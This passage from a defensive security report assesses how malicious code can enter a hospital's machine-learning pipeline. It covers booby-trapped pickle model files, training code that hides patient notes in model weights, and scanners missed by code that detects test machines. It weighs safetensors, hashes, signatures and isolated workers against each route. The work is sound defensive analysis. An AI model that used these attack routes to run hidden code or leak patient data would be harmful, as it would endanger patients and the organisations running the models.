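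RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study, including four that used a previously unpublished flaw. The researchers also ran it on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, all of which were malicious. Nobody checked the unflagged files by hand, so the number it missed is unknown. They left out about 12% of the files they had collected because those needed extra packages, and they tested the rest only as they loaded. Like ModelTracer, RE-MOAT could also miss code that detects when it is on a test machine.

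Isolating the training machine can't stop malicious training code from hiding patient notes in the model's weights, because the finished model still has to leave the machine. It is safer for the hospital to keep the weights private, control who can query the model, and train only with code it has good reason to trust.

### The hospital's entry routes

The table shows how these defences apply to the ways code could enter the hospital's pipeline, assuming the hospital has set up each defence properly, keeps its software patched, and uses keys between its isolated workers.

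| Route | Safetensors or a restricted loader | Recorded hashes and a waiting period | Signatures | Isolated workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle in a stranger's model | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Limited |
| Python files or settings that come with a model | Untouched | Limited | Untouched | Limited |
| Dataset that reads private files or contains templates | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Limited |
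| Malicious release of a trusted package | Untouched | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Checkpoint that an insider swaps in the shared store | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Limited |
| Pickled message to an open port | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Limited |
| Training code that hides notes in the weights | Untouched | Limited | Untouched | Untouched |

"Stopped" means the attacker's code doesn't run. An insider could still swap a safetensors checkpoint for one with worse weights, and only a hash or a signature would reveal the swap. Hashes limit the damage from a model's own Python files because the publisher can't change those files after the hospital has read them.

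Datasets and open ports are the weakest points, since three of the four defences in the table don't protect them. The flaws need to be fixed in the software that reads the data or the messages. Until then the hospital depends on isolation, which helps against almost every route but doesn't prevent an attack through any of them. If it has time for only two changes, it should probably isolate the workers that open outside files and require safetensors. Recorded hashes would come next, because they take little work to add.

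### Do strict settings break too much?

Strict settings break some existing models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), PyTorch's restricted loader would have rejected at least one model. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

Some library developers respond by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Flair's users therefore lose the protection without choosing to, and may not know it.

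The problem seems to be shrinking. In March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle. The 9.3% that Qin and colleagues found covers only repositories created from July 2025 onwards, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most new models avoid pickle. If the restricted loader also rejected 15.4% of the newer repositories that contain a pickle, it would affect about one new popular repository in 70. That is a rough guess, because the models still using pickle may be the ones that need it most, while others also come with a safetensors copy.

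Kellas and colleagues found that even some fine-tuned versions of newer models, such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, still included an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The hospital doesn't need that file to run the model and can leave it out.

Safetensors can also make models load faster. According to its documentation, loading BLOOM, a very large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds, compared with ten minutes using ordinary PyTorch files. The figure comes from the format's own developers, but speed would help explain why people switched voluntarily. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes Safetensors as the default format for sharing models on the company's site, and says the company is working with PyTorch's developers on using the format within PyTorch.

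Old software may be harder to replace than old file formats. Digregorio and colleagues report that, after Keras released version 3.9.0 with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. They don't treat the download counts as rigorous proof, and some of the downloads may come from automated systems that nobody has updated. Anyone still using those 2023 versions is exposed to flaws that Keras has already fixed.

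How much extra work strict settings create depends heavily on the kind of model. If the hospital wanted YOLO to find objects in medical scans, it might need to keep an isolated machine just for loading pickles, or spend a few days converting its models. For its text summariser, it could use one of the many language models that already come as safetensors and need no custom code, so its data scientists would hardly notice the strict settings.
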